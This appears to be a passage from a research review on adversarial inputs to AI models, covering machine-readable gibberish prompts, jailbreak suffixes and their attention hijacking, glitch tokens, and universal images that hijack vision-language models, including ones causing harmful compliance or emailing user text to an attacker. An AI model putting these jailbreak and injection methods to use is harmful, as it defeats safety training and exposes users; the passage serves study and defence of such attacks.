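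Averages for separate tokens were not enough for complex prompts. They cannot distinguish "housework" from "workhouse", for example, because both words contain the same two tokens. Spingarn and colleagues therefore averaged only over sentences in which the tokens formed the right word and that word was in the right place. These averages produced pictures about as good as those from the full embeddings. Much of the information these generators use is therefore the meaning of whole words, which the encoder assembles from their tokens. The encoder has not learned to combine the tokens of an invented word, so the result could be a guess based on those tokens or something unrelated.

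Spingarn and colleagues did not test nonsense strings, but they left rare words and misspellings out of one benchmark because the models often failed on them even with the full embeddings. Newer generators evidently still handle unfamiliar strings poorly, but these failures do not show that a nonsense phrase would consistently produce images of the same subject, such as birds.

Nobody seems to have published a test of the 2022 strings on the image generators of 2025 and 2026. Weaviate's *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, a short post from a software company, reports that DALL-E 3 wrote "cagama gur gerano" in a picture and drew a fantasy creature when given the phrase as a prompt. This is a single informal example, and almost any strange animal would have counted as a success.

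## Nonsense text that language models understand

A made-up word can steer an image generator because its pieces resemble real words. Language models also respond to much longer and messier nonsense, such as a paragraph of code fragments, stray punctuation and words from several languages. Such text could be noise that happens to push a model in some direction, or it could have content that the model can use, and the evidence suggests that this varies by string. Some gibberish preserves much of the content of a readable passage, mostly because it keeps some of the original words. The strings that get past a chatbot's safeguards seem to work by reducing the influence of the rest of the prompt.

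### Turning a passage into gibberish

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, took ordinary passages and searched for strings that people can't read but from which a model can recover the passage. For a passage S, they looked for

S′ = argmaxₓ Σ_M Σ_t log P_M(S | x, t).

Here x is a candidate string, t is an instruction such as "translate this into natural language", and P_M(S | x, t) is the probability that model M replies with the original passage S. Adding the log-probabilities for Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B favours strings that work on both models. A candidate with log-probabilities of −8 and −8 (total −16) beats one with −2 and −20 (total −22), although the second is much better for one model.

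The search began with the passage's words in random order, with exclamation marks scattered among them. It then replaced one token at a time, using gradients to shortlist replacements, as in the search for triggers. One passage was about a girl called Carly, who collected seven starfish with five arms each and a seastar with 14 arms. The final string still contains "starfish", "seastar", "arms" and all three numbers, but they are out of order and surrounded by code fragments and phrases like "algebra dinner!".

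### Questions about unreadable passages

Asking for a translation of the gibberish recovered the exact original in 56% of cases on one set of passages and 66% on another. This is not very surprising, because the search had optimised for translation. Duan and colleagues learned more by asking ordinary questions about the gibberish, and by including five models that had not been used in the search.

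One test used 100 short statements about invented companies and people, so that general knowledge would not help. The other used 100 fairly easy problems from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the models were given the original text, the shuffled text that the search started from, or the final gibberish.

| Model | Statements: original | Shuffled | Gibberish | Maths: original | Shuffled | Gibberish |
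|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 99 | 29 | 63 | 58 | 18 | 50 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98 | 35 | 65 | 97 | 21 | 41 |
| Llama 3 70B | 97 | 73 | 93 | 100 | 38 | 75 |
| GPT-3.5 | 98 | 73 | 93 | 91 | 32 | 53 |
| GPT-4o | 98 | 61 | 88 | 95 | 25 | 53 |
| Average | 98 | 54 | 80 | 88 | 27 | 54 |

On average, the five models kept 82.0% of their original accuracy on the statements and 61.6% on the maths problems. The maths figure was only about 55% when the passage came in one message and the question in the next. Llama 3 8B accounts for much of the difference, because it did unusually badly on the original problems in the format that gave 61.6%.

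The gibberish also worked on models that were not used in the search. Mistral and Vicuna, the two that were used, averaged 31% on the gibberish maths problems, less than any of the five other models. If the strings exploited quirks of Mistral and Vicuna, those two would probably have scored higher than the others. Models could also solve some of the gibberish problems without being trained as chatbots. Given eight worked examples in plain English, the untuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B solved 38% and 42% of the gibberish problems, compared with 71% and 87% of the originals.

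### How much the surviving words explain

Shuffled text, which keeps every word of the original, gave 54% accuracy on the statements. Many of those questions ask only for a name or an action, and the marking looked for keywords, so a model could often succeed by picking out the right word. The search raised accuracy over shuffled text by about 26 percentage points on the statements and 28 on the maths problems. Something besides the original words must therefore help, perhaps a more useful order or added tokens that give clues to how the words relate.

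Duan and colleagues looked for the source of this improvement inside Llama 3 8B. They removed tokens one at a time and measured how much the model's final internal representation changed. Removing an original word usually changed it more than removing an inserted fragment. The model's representation of the gibberish also became more like that of the original passage as it read the question. The question apparently helps the model sort the words, and the researchers warn that the same gibberish might have a different effect next to unrelated text.

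Another control does not rule out the surviving words as an explanation, because it can remove facts needed to solve a problem. The researchers kept only the most influential 30%, 50% or 70% of each maths problem's tokens, in their original order, sometimes with random tokens in between. No model scored above 28% on these versions, whereas Llama 3 70B scored 75% on the gibberish. But the 70% version of the starfish problem omits the number 14, so nobody could work out the total number of arms, while the gibberish version still has all three numbers. A fairer control would keep every name and number and drop only the other words.

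The researchers also tried barring the original words from the search and reported much worse results. This suggests that the gibberish gets most of its content from words a person could also find in it. A patient reader could probably solve the starfish problem from its gibberish version. Testing human readers would show how unreadable these passages are.

Models can also learn from such text. Duan and colleagues trained three models on about 1,000 gibberish instructions paired with normal answers. In comparisons with models trained on readable instructions, a GPT-4o judge preferred their replies 47% to 52% of the time, where 50% means equal quality. However, the models may have learned much of this from the readable answers. On a mixed set of benchmarks, Gemma 2 9B scored 60.5% after training on either gibberish or readable instructions, and 58.2% when the instructions were blank. The benefit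 was clearer for Llama 3 70B, which scored 74.8% with gibberish instructions and 63.1% with blank ones.

A separate experiment with maths problems gives better evidence that the strings have something in common. Models trained on gibberish problems solved 31.8% of new gibberish problems on average, compared with 20.6% for models trained on the readable versions. They could only have improved if the gibberish had regularities that carried over between problems.

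### Earlier studies of gibberish prompts

A year earlier, Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, studied gibberish that makes a model produce a particular sentence. They searched for strings of 20 tokens that would make Llama 2 and Vicuna models write sentences taken from Wikipedia, news headlines, office emails and a collection of toxic text. The success rate ranged from 13% to 81%, depending on the model and the source of the sentence. Toxic sentences were the easiest to produce on all four models, even though safety training should have made them harder to produce. The researchers concluded that this training may not extend to such unusual inputs.

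To find out whether the strings had any structure, they measured conditional entropy, which is the average uncertainty about a token when the one before it is known:

H(Y|X) = −Σ p(x, y) log [ p(x, y) / p(x) ].

Conditional entropy is lower when each token in a text makes the next easier to predict. It was 13.08 for the gibberish prompts, compared with 13.35 for random strings and 12.06 for natural prompts. The gibberish was therefore slightly more predictable than random strings, about a fifth of the way towards natural language. These estimates come from a small collection of short prompts, so the order of the three values is more informative than their size.

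Individual tokens also revealed the purpose of some strings. Prompts for Wikipedia sentences often contained "wiki" or "ipedia", although neither appeared in the sentences themselves, and prompts for headlines sometimes contained "news" or "title". On average, about two of the 20 tokens came from the target sentence, but strings with more of these tokens were not significantly more successful. Removing or replacing one token made more than 70% of the strings fail, which suggests that they depend on an exact combination of tokens as well as on a few meaningful words.

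Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, had already compared how models internally process readable and machine-made prompts. The task was to complete facts, such as which continent a place belongs to. OPT-1.3b, a small open model, answered correctly 28.8% of the time with prompts written by people and 46.1% of the time with five-token strings found by a gradient-guided search. One of the strings for continents contained "Antarctica" among unrelated fragments, so these prompts too could contain words related to the task.

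Human and machine-made prompts activated largely different internal units. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap in active units was 33 to 66 for prompts of the same kind and 13 to 26 for prompts of different kinds. Units typical of human prompts responded to ordinary words, while those typical of machine-made prompts responded more to code and special characters. That last comparison rests on only six units for human prompts and four for the token strings in OPT-1.3b. Kervadec and colleagues do not explain why the difference exists or how units that respond to code help to retrieve a fact.

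The overlap between human and machine-made prompts tended to be higher in OPT-1.3b than in a version about a quarter of its size. Larger models may process the two kinds of text more similarly, which would fit the later finding that a gibberish passage comes to resemble its original inside Llama 3 8B. But a model of any size might handle the 2023 prompts, which specified a task, differently from the 2025 strings, which contained the facts the model needed.

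### System prompts unrelated to the task

Text that contains no information about a task can still affect a model's performance on it. Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, tested this with system prompts, which are standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. They had a language model write prompts about irrelevant topics such as rituals and personas, rejected any that mentioned the task, and kept those that produced the best scores on practice questions.

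On Qwen3.5-27B, the chosen irrelevant prompts averaged 73.2% accuracy over seven benchmarks, compared with 60.1% for the best of seven well-known general-purpose prompts and 68.0% for a program that tailors its prompts to each benchmark. On three smaller models, the irrelevant prompts scored 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points below the best alternative. The comparison with general-purpose prompts is uneven because only the irrelevant prompts were selected for their scores on each benchmark.

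Batorski and colleagues then replaced most of the English with meaningless strings of letters, digits and punctuation, and tested these prompts on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options each. The table compares the prompts' average accuracy with that of the best general-purpose prompt for each model.

| Model | Best general-purpose prompt | Irrelevant English | Mostly gibberish |
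|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 36.7% | 32.2% | 29.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40.0% | 31.9% | 29.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 34.4% | 33.3% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1% | 54.4% | 55.2% |

Gibberish was clearly better than the general-purpose prompts on only one of the four models. The scores are consistent with a test of 90 questions, in which case the advantage on OLMo is one question.

The gibberish prompts also kept enough English to specify how the model should present its answer. Batorski and colleagues conclude that such structural constraints can change a model's behaviour even when the surrounding text is incoherent. If so, the meaningless part may contribute little. Comparing the model's results on each full prompt with its results on the English words alone would show whether it does.

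Readable text worked better for more specific effects. When the researchers searched for prompts that would make Qwen3.5-27B always choose option A, irrelevant English worked on 99.7% of questions and gibberish on 56.7%. They also report success in steering models towards wrong answers, but this is weak evidence because random guessing among four options is wrong 75% of the time. Qwen3.5-27B answered 63.3% of questions wrongly with gibberish prompts, only slightly more than the 58.9% with the best general-purpose prompt.

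Most of the irrelevant English prompts found for OLMo worked poorly on other models and benchmarks. The gibberish passages of Duan and colleagues transferred much better, probably because they contain facts that any capable model can use. A prompt that only improves how a model answers may depend more on how that particular model behaves.

### Optimised suffixes and the start of the answer

The best-known gibberish prompts are the suffixes that Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). Adding one of these suffixes to the end of a harmful request makes a safety-trained model more likely to comply. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) investigated why some suffixes are more universal than others, meaning that they succeed on a larger share of a set of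 741 harmful requests. The strongest suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, their main model, succeeded on 20% to 60% of the requests.

The researchers attribute the suffix's effect to its influence on the few tokens that a chat program inserts after the user's message to mark where the answer should begin. Language models pass information between tokens through a mechanism called attention, in which each token draws on earlier ones to different degrees. When the researchers stopped these inserted tokens from drawing on the suffix, nearly all of the previously successful attacks failed. Blocking the suffix's influence on other parts of the text had much less effect.

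The researchers then measured how much each part of the prompt contributes at the last position before the answer. If y is the total that attention adds there, and y_T is the share that comes from a group of tokens T, the group's dominance is

D(T) = (y_T · y) / ‖y‖².

The scores for all parts of the text add up to 1. In an invented two-dimensional example, suppose y is (3, 4), of which the suffix contributes (2.4, 3.6) and the rest of the text contributes (0.6, 0.4). The suffix's dominance is then 21.6/25, or about 0.86, and the dominance of the rest of the text is about 0.14.

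Optimised suffixes had about 1.5 times the dominance of other added text, including irrelevant sentences, formatting instructions and a handwritten attempt to get past the safeguards. In some layers, nearly everything that attention added came from the suffix, and almost nothing came from the harmful request. This may explain why the model doesn't refuse, since the position where it starts its answer has received little information about the request. It can still give a relevant answer because later positions can draw on the request directly.

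More universal suffixes also tended to be more dominant. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between universality and dominance in one of the model's later layers was 0.55, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. The relationship remained when Ben-Tov and colleagues looked only at cases where the model had refused, so dominance is not just a by-product of successful attacks. Much of the variation is still unexplained, and the researchers did not study in detail what the suffix's contribution represents.

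Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers weakened some of the connections from the user's message to the last positions. They reduced the 1% with the highest attention scores to a tenth of their strength. The success rate of a set of attacks fell from about 60% to 9% on Gemma 2 2B, 16% on Qwen2.5 1.5B and 24% on Llama 3.1 8B. Scores on two ordinary benchmarks fell by at most about two percentage points. All three models are small and open, and the suffixes had not been designed to withstand this change.

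On this account, a suffix, unlike a gibberish passage about starfish, needs no readable message to have an effect. Its tokens have an effect because the model attends to them strongly, though nobody has explained why it does so for these particular fragments. Such suffixes have had limited success against closed models from 2025. Lian, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* that the suffixes worked on 31.33% of harmful requests to GPT-4.1, compared with 16.33% for the requests alone, and on none to GPT-5. The study tested no closed models from 2026.

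### Glitch tokens

Glitch tokens are a much simpler cause of some unreadable behaviour. They are entries in a model's vocabulary that make the model behave strangely, for instance by failing to repeat a word it has just been given. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) traces many of them to the way developers build language models. Developers usually create the tokeniser first, by merging letters and word pieces that often occur together in a collection of text. If a username appears many times in that collection, all or part of it can become a token. If the model's training text then hardly ever contains that token, the model never learns a useful embedding for it.

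Models that share a vocabulary show the effect of training the tokeniser and the model on different data. The developers of GPT-NeoX 20B used the same dataset for both, and Land and Bartolo confirmed only ten under-trained tokens in it. They confirmed 178 in OLMo 7B, which uses GPT-NeoX's tokeniser but different training data. Similarly, "SolidGoldMagikarp" was a confirmed glitch token in GPT-J, which borrowed GPT-2's tokeniser, but not in GPT-2 itself.

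Researchers can find under-trained tokens by examining a model's parameters. In many models, the embedding of a token that never appears in training stays near its small starting value or shrinks towards zero. Land and Bartolo used such signs to pick the most suspicious 2% of tokens, then tested whether the model could repeat them. Models typically failed to repeat 0.1% to 1% of their whole vocabulary. For OLMo, whose training data is public, the signs closely matched how often each token had appeared in training. Using a different measure, *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) estimates that about 6,000 tokens, or 3.87% of the vocabulary of Qwen2.5-1.5B, are effectively unused.

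Newer models still have glitch tokens. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of them in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. In one of its examples, a model correctly describes "fort awesome" as an icon library. But it describes "fortawesome", which looks almost the same to a person but is a single token, as a game about building forts.

Tang and colleagues count a token as a glitch if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. By this broader definition, 17.2% of Llama 3.1 8B's vocabulary and 11.9% of Qwen3.8-27B's are glitch tokens. These shares are not comparable with the 0.1% to 1% above. Many of the tokens may have been well trained, since models often struggle to spell common words or count their letters.

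Their repair leaves the model unchanged and splits the same text into different tokens. For each glitch token, they searched for a sequence of ordinary tokens that spells the same string and passes their tests. Across ten models, this fixed 85.10% of the glitch tokens without causing new failures on normal ones. Deleting the rules that create glitch tokens worked less well because other words depend on the same rules. In Qwen3.8-27B, for example, removing the token "rastructure" also broke up "Infrastructure", which the model had handled correctly as a single token.

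## A single image meant to control every answer

Images give an attacker finer control over a model's input than text does, so researchers looked for a single image that would control a vision-language model's answers whatever the user asked. They found such images easily for models whose parameters they had, but the images almost never worked on other models. Perturbations that only spoil a model's answers, or change what a picture seems to show, transfer to other models much better.

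### One perturbation for many pictures

The idea comes from work on image classifiers. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for one perturbation v, within a limit on each pixel value, that would change a classifier's label for most photographs:

P( k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here x is a photograph drawn at random, k(x) is the classifier's label for it, and δ is the share of photographs on which the perturbation may fail. The search starts with v at zero and goes through a set of photographs one at a time. Whenever v fails to change a photograph's label, the search computes the smallest extra change that would, adds it to v, and trims the total back to the limit. It stops when v changes the label on the required share of the set.

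When limited to changing each pixel value by at most 10 out of 255, perturbations computed from 10,000 photographs changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of new photographs, depending on the network. For GoogLeNet, 500 photographs, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 classes, were enough to change the labels of more than 30% of new ones.

The perturbations also transferred between networks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made one on each of six networks and tested it on the other five, where it changed between 39.2% and 74.0% of the labels. They counted any change of label as a success and did not choose the new labels. GoogLeNet gave most perturbed photographs one of a few dominant labels, perhaps because those labels cover large regions of the space of possible images.

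### One picture for many questions

For vision-language models, "universal" usually has a different meaning. The attacker makes one complete image, which has to work with any text the user enters. Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, wrote the aim as

x̂ = argminₓ Σ_q L( M(x, q), B(q) ).

Here x is the image, q is a user's text, B(q) is the answer the attacker wants, and M(x, q) is the model's token-by-token prediction of that answer. Summing the loss L over thousands of ordinary instructions makes the image work on instructions that were not in the search, just as averaging over reviews makes a trigger work on new reviews.

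Bailey and colleagues tested four kinds of behaviour on a version of LLaVA with 13 billion parameters. Their images made the model reply with a fixed sentence, copy the user's text into a command that would email it to the attacker, comply with harmful requests, or answer as though a false statement were true. Each attack succeeded more than 80% of the time. The fixed-sentence attack counted as a success only if the reply matched the sentence exactly.

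The false statement was that the Eiffel Tower had moved to Rome. Writing thousands of sample answers consistent with it would have taken a lot of work, so the team put a written instruction saying so in front of ordinary user texts and recorded the probabilities the model gave each possible next token. They then searched for an image that produced the same probabilities without the instruction.

Other researchers had tried the more direct approach of moving the image's embedding close to that of the written instruction. This failed because image and text embeddings lie too far apart, and informal tests by Bailey and colleagues supported this finding. An image can therefore have much the same effect as an instruction without resembling it to a person or in the model's embeddings.

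### Failure on other models

All of these attacks were white-box. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested whether such images transfer between models in a much larger study, *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. It covered more than 40 open models, 18 of which they built themselves. Using the same kind of objective, they searched for images that would make a model comply with harmful requests, and they summed the losses of all the models under attack. Another language model, Claude 3 Opus, judged whether the replies were both harmful and useful to someone with harmful aims, so nonsense replies did not count.

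Attacking one model at a time always worked, usually within 500 gradient steps, and the images also worked on requests not used in the search. Safety training of the underlying language model did not slow the attack. But the images had no effect on any other model, even one with the same image encoder or the same language model as the attacked model. Schaeffer and colleagues varied the image encoder, the language model, its instruction and safety training, the set of harmful requests, and whether the search started from noise or a photograph, but none of these changes made the images work on other models.

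Attacking several models at once often helps an attack transfer to other models, so the researchers also made images to attack three groups of eight models. Each image worked on all eight models in its group and on none outside it. Fooling eight models took about as many steps as fooling one.

Some transfer occurred between nearly identical models. The table gives approximate scores for harmful and useful replies. The attacked model scored about 87.5%.

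| Target, compared with the attacked model | Score before the attack | Score with the image |
|---|---|---|
| Same starting point, additional training data | 15% | 40–60% |
| Same model after two more passes through its training data | 30% | 40% |
| Same starting point, connector trained alone first | No transfer | No transfer |

The last row is the most informative because it shows that a difference in training was enough to stop the attack, even though the models began with identical parts. Some developers, including LLaVA's, train the connector, which produces the visual tokens, alone before training it together with the language model, while others train both together from the start. An image made using eight models closely related to a target worked almost as well on the target as a direct attack, but it also failed on the model whose connector had been trained alone first.

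Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that an image may give the attack too much freedom. A suffix of 20 tokens can take roughly 10¹⁰⁰ forms, while one of their images can take about 10 to the power of 1.9 million, so the search can find an image that works on the attacked models without exploiting anything they share with other models. This explanation fits the finding that eight models were easy to fool at once.

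Schaeffer and colleagues also questioned an earlier report of successful transfer by Niu and colleagues, who had counted an attack as successful if the reply did not begin with a standard refusal. In one of that study's examples, the target model gave nearly the same harmful reply without an image. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that serious efforts to find transferable images mostly failed, not that such images are impossible.

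### The same function in different coordinates

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, proposed a more general explanation. They distinguish attacks that change a model's input from attacks that change its representation, the list of internal numbers it computes from that input. Attacks on the input can transfer to other models because models trained on similar data learn to give similar outputs for the same input, but attacks on representations usually cannot because each model arranges its internal numbers differently.

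Their derivation starts with a simple network that computes a representation φ(x) of H numbers and multiplies it by a list of weights w:

f(x) = w · φ(x).

A second network has the same representation in different coordinates, φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x), and adjusts its weights to match, w̃ = Qᵀw. The matrix Q can be any invertible one, such as a rotation. The two changes cancel out:

w̃ · φ̃(x) = wᵀQQ⁻¹φ(x) = w · φ(x).

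The two networks therefore give the same output for every input, including perturbed ones, so any attack on the data damages both equally.

Now suppose that an attacker adds δ to the representation instead. The first network's output changes by w · δ, but the second's changes by

w̃ · δ = (Qᵀw) · δ = w · (Qδ).

For example, suppose the first network has φ(x) = (2, 1) and w = (3, 1), so its output is 7. If Q is a quarter turn, the second network has φ̃(x) = (1, −2) and w̃ = (1, −3), and its output is also 7. Adding (0.3, 0.1) to the first representation raises the output to 8. Adding the same vector to the second representation leaves the output at 7, because one term rises by 0.3 and the other falls by 0.3.

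For a change of fixed length, the most damaging δ points in the direction of w. The damage to the second network, as a fraction of the damage to the first, is then

R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ,

where θ is the angle between w and Qw. If Q is a random rotation or reflection, Qw points in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost always close to a right angle from any given one. R therefore averages zero, and its typical size is

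E|R| ≈ √( 2 / (πH) ).

With H = 4,096, a common size for a language model's representations, this is about 1.2%. Half the time, this small effect goes in the wrong direction, so the attack slightly helps the second network. As H grows, the typical effect shrinks slowly, halving each time H quadruples, but the chance of strong transfer falls exponentially. For H = 4,096, the formula from Gupta and colleagues gives a chance below three in a billion that R is 0.1 or more in either direction.

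The researchers acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation. Real networks also don't compute identical functions, so attacks on data should transfer imperfectly. Nakkiran's perturbations changed the data, and they fooled one classifier but hardly ever a newly trained one. Attacking the data therefore makes transfer possible but doesn't guarantee it.

### Tests on classifiers and language models

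Gupta and colleagues first trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points. They searched for perturbations that would make a classifier label pictures of one class as another, and applied them either to the pixels or to the output of an internal layer. Pixel perturbations transferred to the other classifiers with little or no loss of effect. Internal perturbations worked on the attacked classifiers but rarely on others. The exceptions mostly came from the first layer, where the networks may not yet have diverged much. Attacking up to seven classifiers at once did not improve transfer.

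For language models, the researchers compared text suffixes with soft prompts, which are lists of embeddings that an attacker can adjust freely and that need not match any token. They put 80 of these embeddings before harmful requests and tested them on other models with representations of the same length. The soft prompts mostly failed to make those models more harmful, whereas Zou and colleagues had reported some transfer for text suffixes. This evidence is weaker because repeated searches gave very different results even on the model originally attacked.

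Another test supports the role of coordinates more directly. The team fine-tuned one small Llama 3 model on three datasets and saved it at several points, producing 13 closely related versions. Soft prompts transferred well among them. For the same text, cosine similarity between two versions' representations was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models.

Some of the independent pairs nevertheless scored as high as 0.99 on a second measure, CKA, which compares how two models arrange many texts relative to one another and ignores rotations. Like the two networks in the derivation, those pairs have similar arrangements in different coordinates.

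The last comparison used 16 vision-language models from the collection on which most of the image attacks had failed. Gupta and colleagues made text suffixes on two models at a time and tested them, without any image, on the other 14. Success ranged from 0% to 100% and was higher when the target shared a language model with a model used to make the suffix. Sharing a language model had not been enough for images to transfer, so text and image attacks do differ, even though the suffixes did not work on every model.

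### Whether an image counts as data

The explanation depends on treating an image as a change to a vision-language model's representation, but the derivation defines pixels as data. If two vision-language models computed the same function of pixels and text, an attack image would transfer perfectly between them. Treating the image as a change to the representation makes sense only for the language model inside, which receives visual tokens from a separately trained connector.

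Gupta and colleagues tested this by comparing models' representations of 100 ordinary pictures at several stages. Just after the connector, no two models had similar representations. By the last layer of the language model, those built on the same language model had become similar again. The team then skipped the image encoder and connector and searched directly for harmful visual tokens, which did transfer to other models.

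That result locates the failure in the connector, which agrees with the earlier finding that a different way of training the connector stops transfer. The result is of little use to attackers, because they can upload an image but cannot normally insert visual tokens. The explanation is also incomplete. Rando and colleagues found no transfer between Chameleon models, which process images and text together from the start instead of attaching an image encoder to a finished language model. Gupta and colleagues suggest that these models also represent images differently, but did not test this.

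Other attacks show that perturbed pixels can work through many different connectors. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) used up to 64 versions of CLIP to make a single perturbation that changed pixel values by at most 12/255. They designed it to move each picture's embedding away from its original position. At every step, the search concentrated on the encoders that the current perturbation fooled least. The finished perturbation worked on nine encoders left out of the search and on four vision-language models.

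Success rate here means the share of a model's normal performance that is lost, so a fall in accuracy from 80% to 20% is a success rate of 75%. With 64 encoders in the search, the success rate averaged 75.6% over eight classification datasets. The table shows results for the vision-language models on a captioning test and a question-answering test.

| Model | Captions | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo-3B | 53.3% | 28.3% |
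| LLaVA-7B | 29.6% | 31.5% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 28.6% | 17.6% |
| BLIP2 | 64.1% | 53.7% |

The results probably differ because this attack changes what the encoder registers in the picture. Developers train each connector to pass that information to its own language model, so false information gets through along with true information. An image that makes a model obey harmful requests may instead need an unusual set of visual tokens that only one particular connector will produce. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

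To people, many of the perturbations look like buildings mixed with scraps of text, but CLIP encoders associate them with unrelated things such as cheese. When Huang and colleagues used encoders trained on satellite and aerial pictures, the perturbations looked like those pictures. The perturbations therefore seem to draw on regularities in the training data, which different encoders can share.

Attackers can also make a model describe a picture as showing a subject they choose. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) made perturbations that do this to commercial models on new pictures. Their method beat the best earlier universal method by 23.7 percentage points on GPT-4o. The failures to transfer therefore apply to images meant to control a model's behaviour, not to every universal perturbation.

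### Disturbing an answer and dictating one

An attack can spoil a model's answer without controlling what it says, and a high success rate can hide the difference. Liu and Lao (2026) measured the two effects separately in *VisInject*. They made universal images meant to get groups of two to four small open models to produce each of seven phrases, such as a web address or a request for a card number. A second program converted each image into a perturbation within 16/255, which they added to seven ordinary pictures. They asked the models harmless questions about these pictures and compared the 6,615 answers with the models' answers to the unaltered pictures.

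The wording changed substantially in 66.4% of cases, and the content changed substantially in 46.6%, as judged by a language model. Only 50 answers (0.756%) contained any trace of the chosen phrase or its subject, and two contained the phrase itself. The table shows these results by model.

| Model | Answers compared | Content changed | Any trace of the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 2,205 | 79.2% | 0.91% |
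| Qwen2-VL-2B | 735 | 56.2% | 0.95% |
| DeepSeek-VL-1.3B | 1,470 | 63.0% | 1.57% |
| BLIP-2 | 2,205 | 0.0% | 0.00% |

BLIP-2 provided a third of the answers and never reacted, which lowers both overall rates. Without it, the content changed in about 70% of answers and a trace of the phrase appeared in 1.1%, so the gap remains wide.

Liu and Lao suggest that BLIP-2 may resist such attacks because its connector compresses each picture into only 32 visual tokens. Huang and colleagues' results make this doubtful, since their perturbation cut BLIP-2's captioning score by 64.1% under a stricter limit. The conversion program could also have removed the effect, as could shrinking each picture to a quarter of its pixels before BLIP-2 received it.

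Both exact matches involved the same picture, a screenshot of computer code. Qwen2.5-VL described it as a web browser and listed the chosen address as part of the text in the picture. Partial matches were vaguer. For example, when asked about a shipping bill, one model mentioned an account number instead of a card number. The clearest successes clustered on documents and screenshots, where such text would be expected. Liu and Lao report this pattern for successes in general, but across all 50 the rate was almost the same for documents and screenshots (0.77%) as for ordinary photographs (0.74%).

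An image can dictate an answer despite these figures, since Bailey and colleagues reliably obtained exact sentences by adjusting the final image directly against the model. In *VisInject*, the conversion program worked from a CLIP embedding of the universal image, which probably preserved its general subject better than its exact words. The low rate therefore applies to this two-step method, although the tested models had also been used in the search and should have been easy targets. A single informal trial on GPT-4o also failed. The model reported distortion in the picture and read the code correctly.

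### Tasks with several images

Many models now accept several pictures at once, and an attacker may control only some of them, such as the advertisements on a web page that an AI agent is reading. In *LAMP*, Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues (2026) designed universal perturbations for this situation and added them to only two of the pictures in a set.

Their search lowers the probability of the right answer and also includes a "contagious" term that spreads the effect to the clean pictures. It rewards the perturbation when tokens from the clean pictures and the question pay more attention to tokens from the perturbed ones. If C is the set of clean tokens, N the set of perturbed ones, and A_ij the attention that token i pays to token j, the term is

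L_contagious = − average over layers and attention heads of Σ_{i∈C} Σ_{j∈N} A_ij.

Minimising it makes the clean tokens draw more of their information from the perturbed pictures.

The team made the perturbations on one model, Mantis-CLIP, with a limit of 12/255, and tested them on that model and six others. The models answered wrongly 75.8% of the time on average across five benchmarks, compared with 56.3% for the strongest earlier attack in each case. Perturbing two pictures worked much better than perturbing one, but perturbing more than two helped little. The attack was strongest when the two perturbed pictures came first in a set and weakest when they were the first and last.

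An attack counts as successful if the model gives any wrong answer, so the figures may include mistakes the models would have made anyway. Those mistakes cannot explain most of the effect, because Qwen-2.5 was wrong on 79% of questions under Ishmam and colleagues' attack but on about 32% when they tried the image attack of Schaeffer and colleagues. Still, guessing among four options would give a wrong answer 75% of the time, so the perturbations may do little more than stop the models from using the pictures.

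The contagious term's contribution is less clear. In one comparison, removing it lowered the success rate on a benchmark from 73.4% to 70.3%, but elsewhere the paper gives 61.1% for what appears to be the same test.

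## Altered images that make commercial models see something else

Images made to control an open model's behaviour almost never worked on other models. Images altered to change what a model sees in them work much better on other models, even closed ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered a photograph of a butterfly. It still looked like a butterfly, but GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite all described it as a person in bed with cats. The team had no access to these models' parameters and sent them no queries while making the image.

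### Moving one picture towards another

The attacker starts with a source picture, which people will see, and a target picture, which the model should describe. They look for a perturbation δ that makes several open image encoders, usually versions of CLIP, give the altered source nearly the same embedding as the target. With M encoders f₁ to f_M, source x_s and target x_t, the aim is to maximise

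(1/M) Σ_m cos( f_m(x_s + δ), f_m(x_t) ),

while changing no pixel value by more than ε. Most studies set ε to 16/255, about 6% of the brightness range. The attacker then gives the finished image to a closed model and relies on transfer.

Averaging over several encoders makes the search less likely to exploit the peculiarities of one. O-Attack, by Nie and colleagues, also penalises variation in similarity across encoders. In simplified form, it maximises μ − λσ², where μ is the average similarity to the target, σ² is the variance of the similarities and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose one altered image has similarities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 on three encoders and another has 0.7 on all three. Both average 0.7, but the first has a variance of 0.08. With λ = 1, the first scores 0.62 and the second scores 0.70, so the search favours the second.

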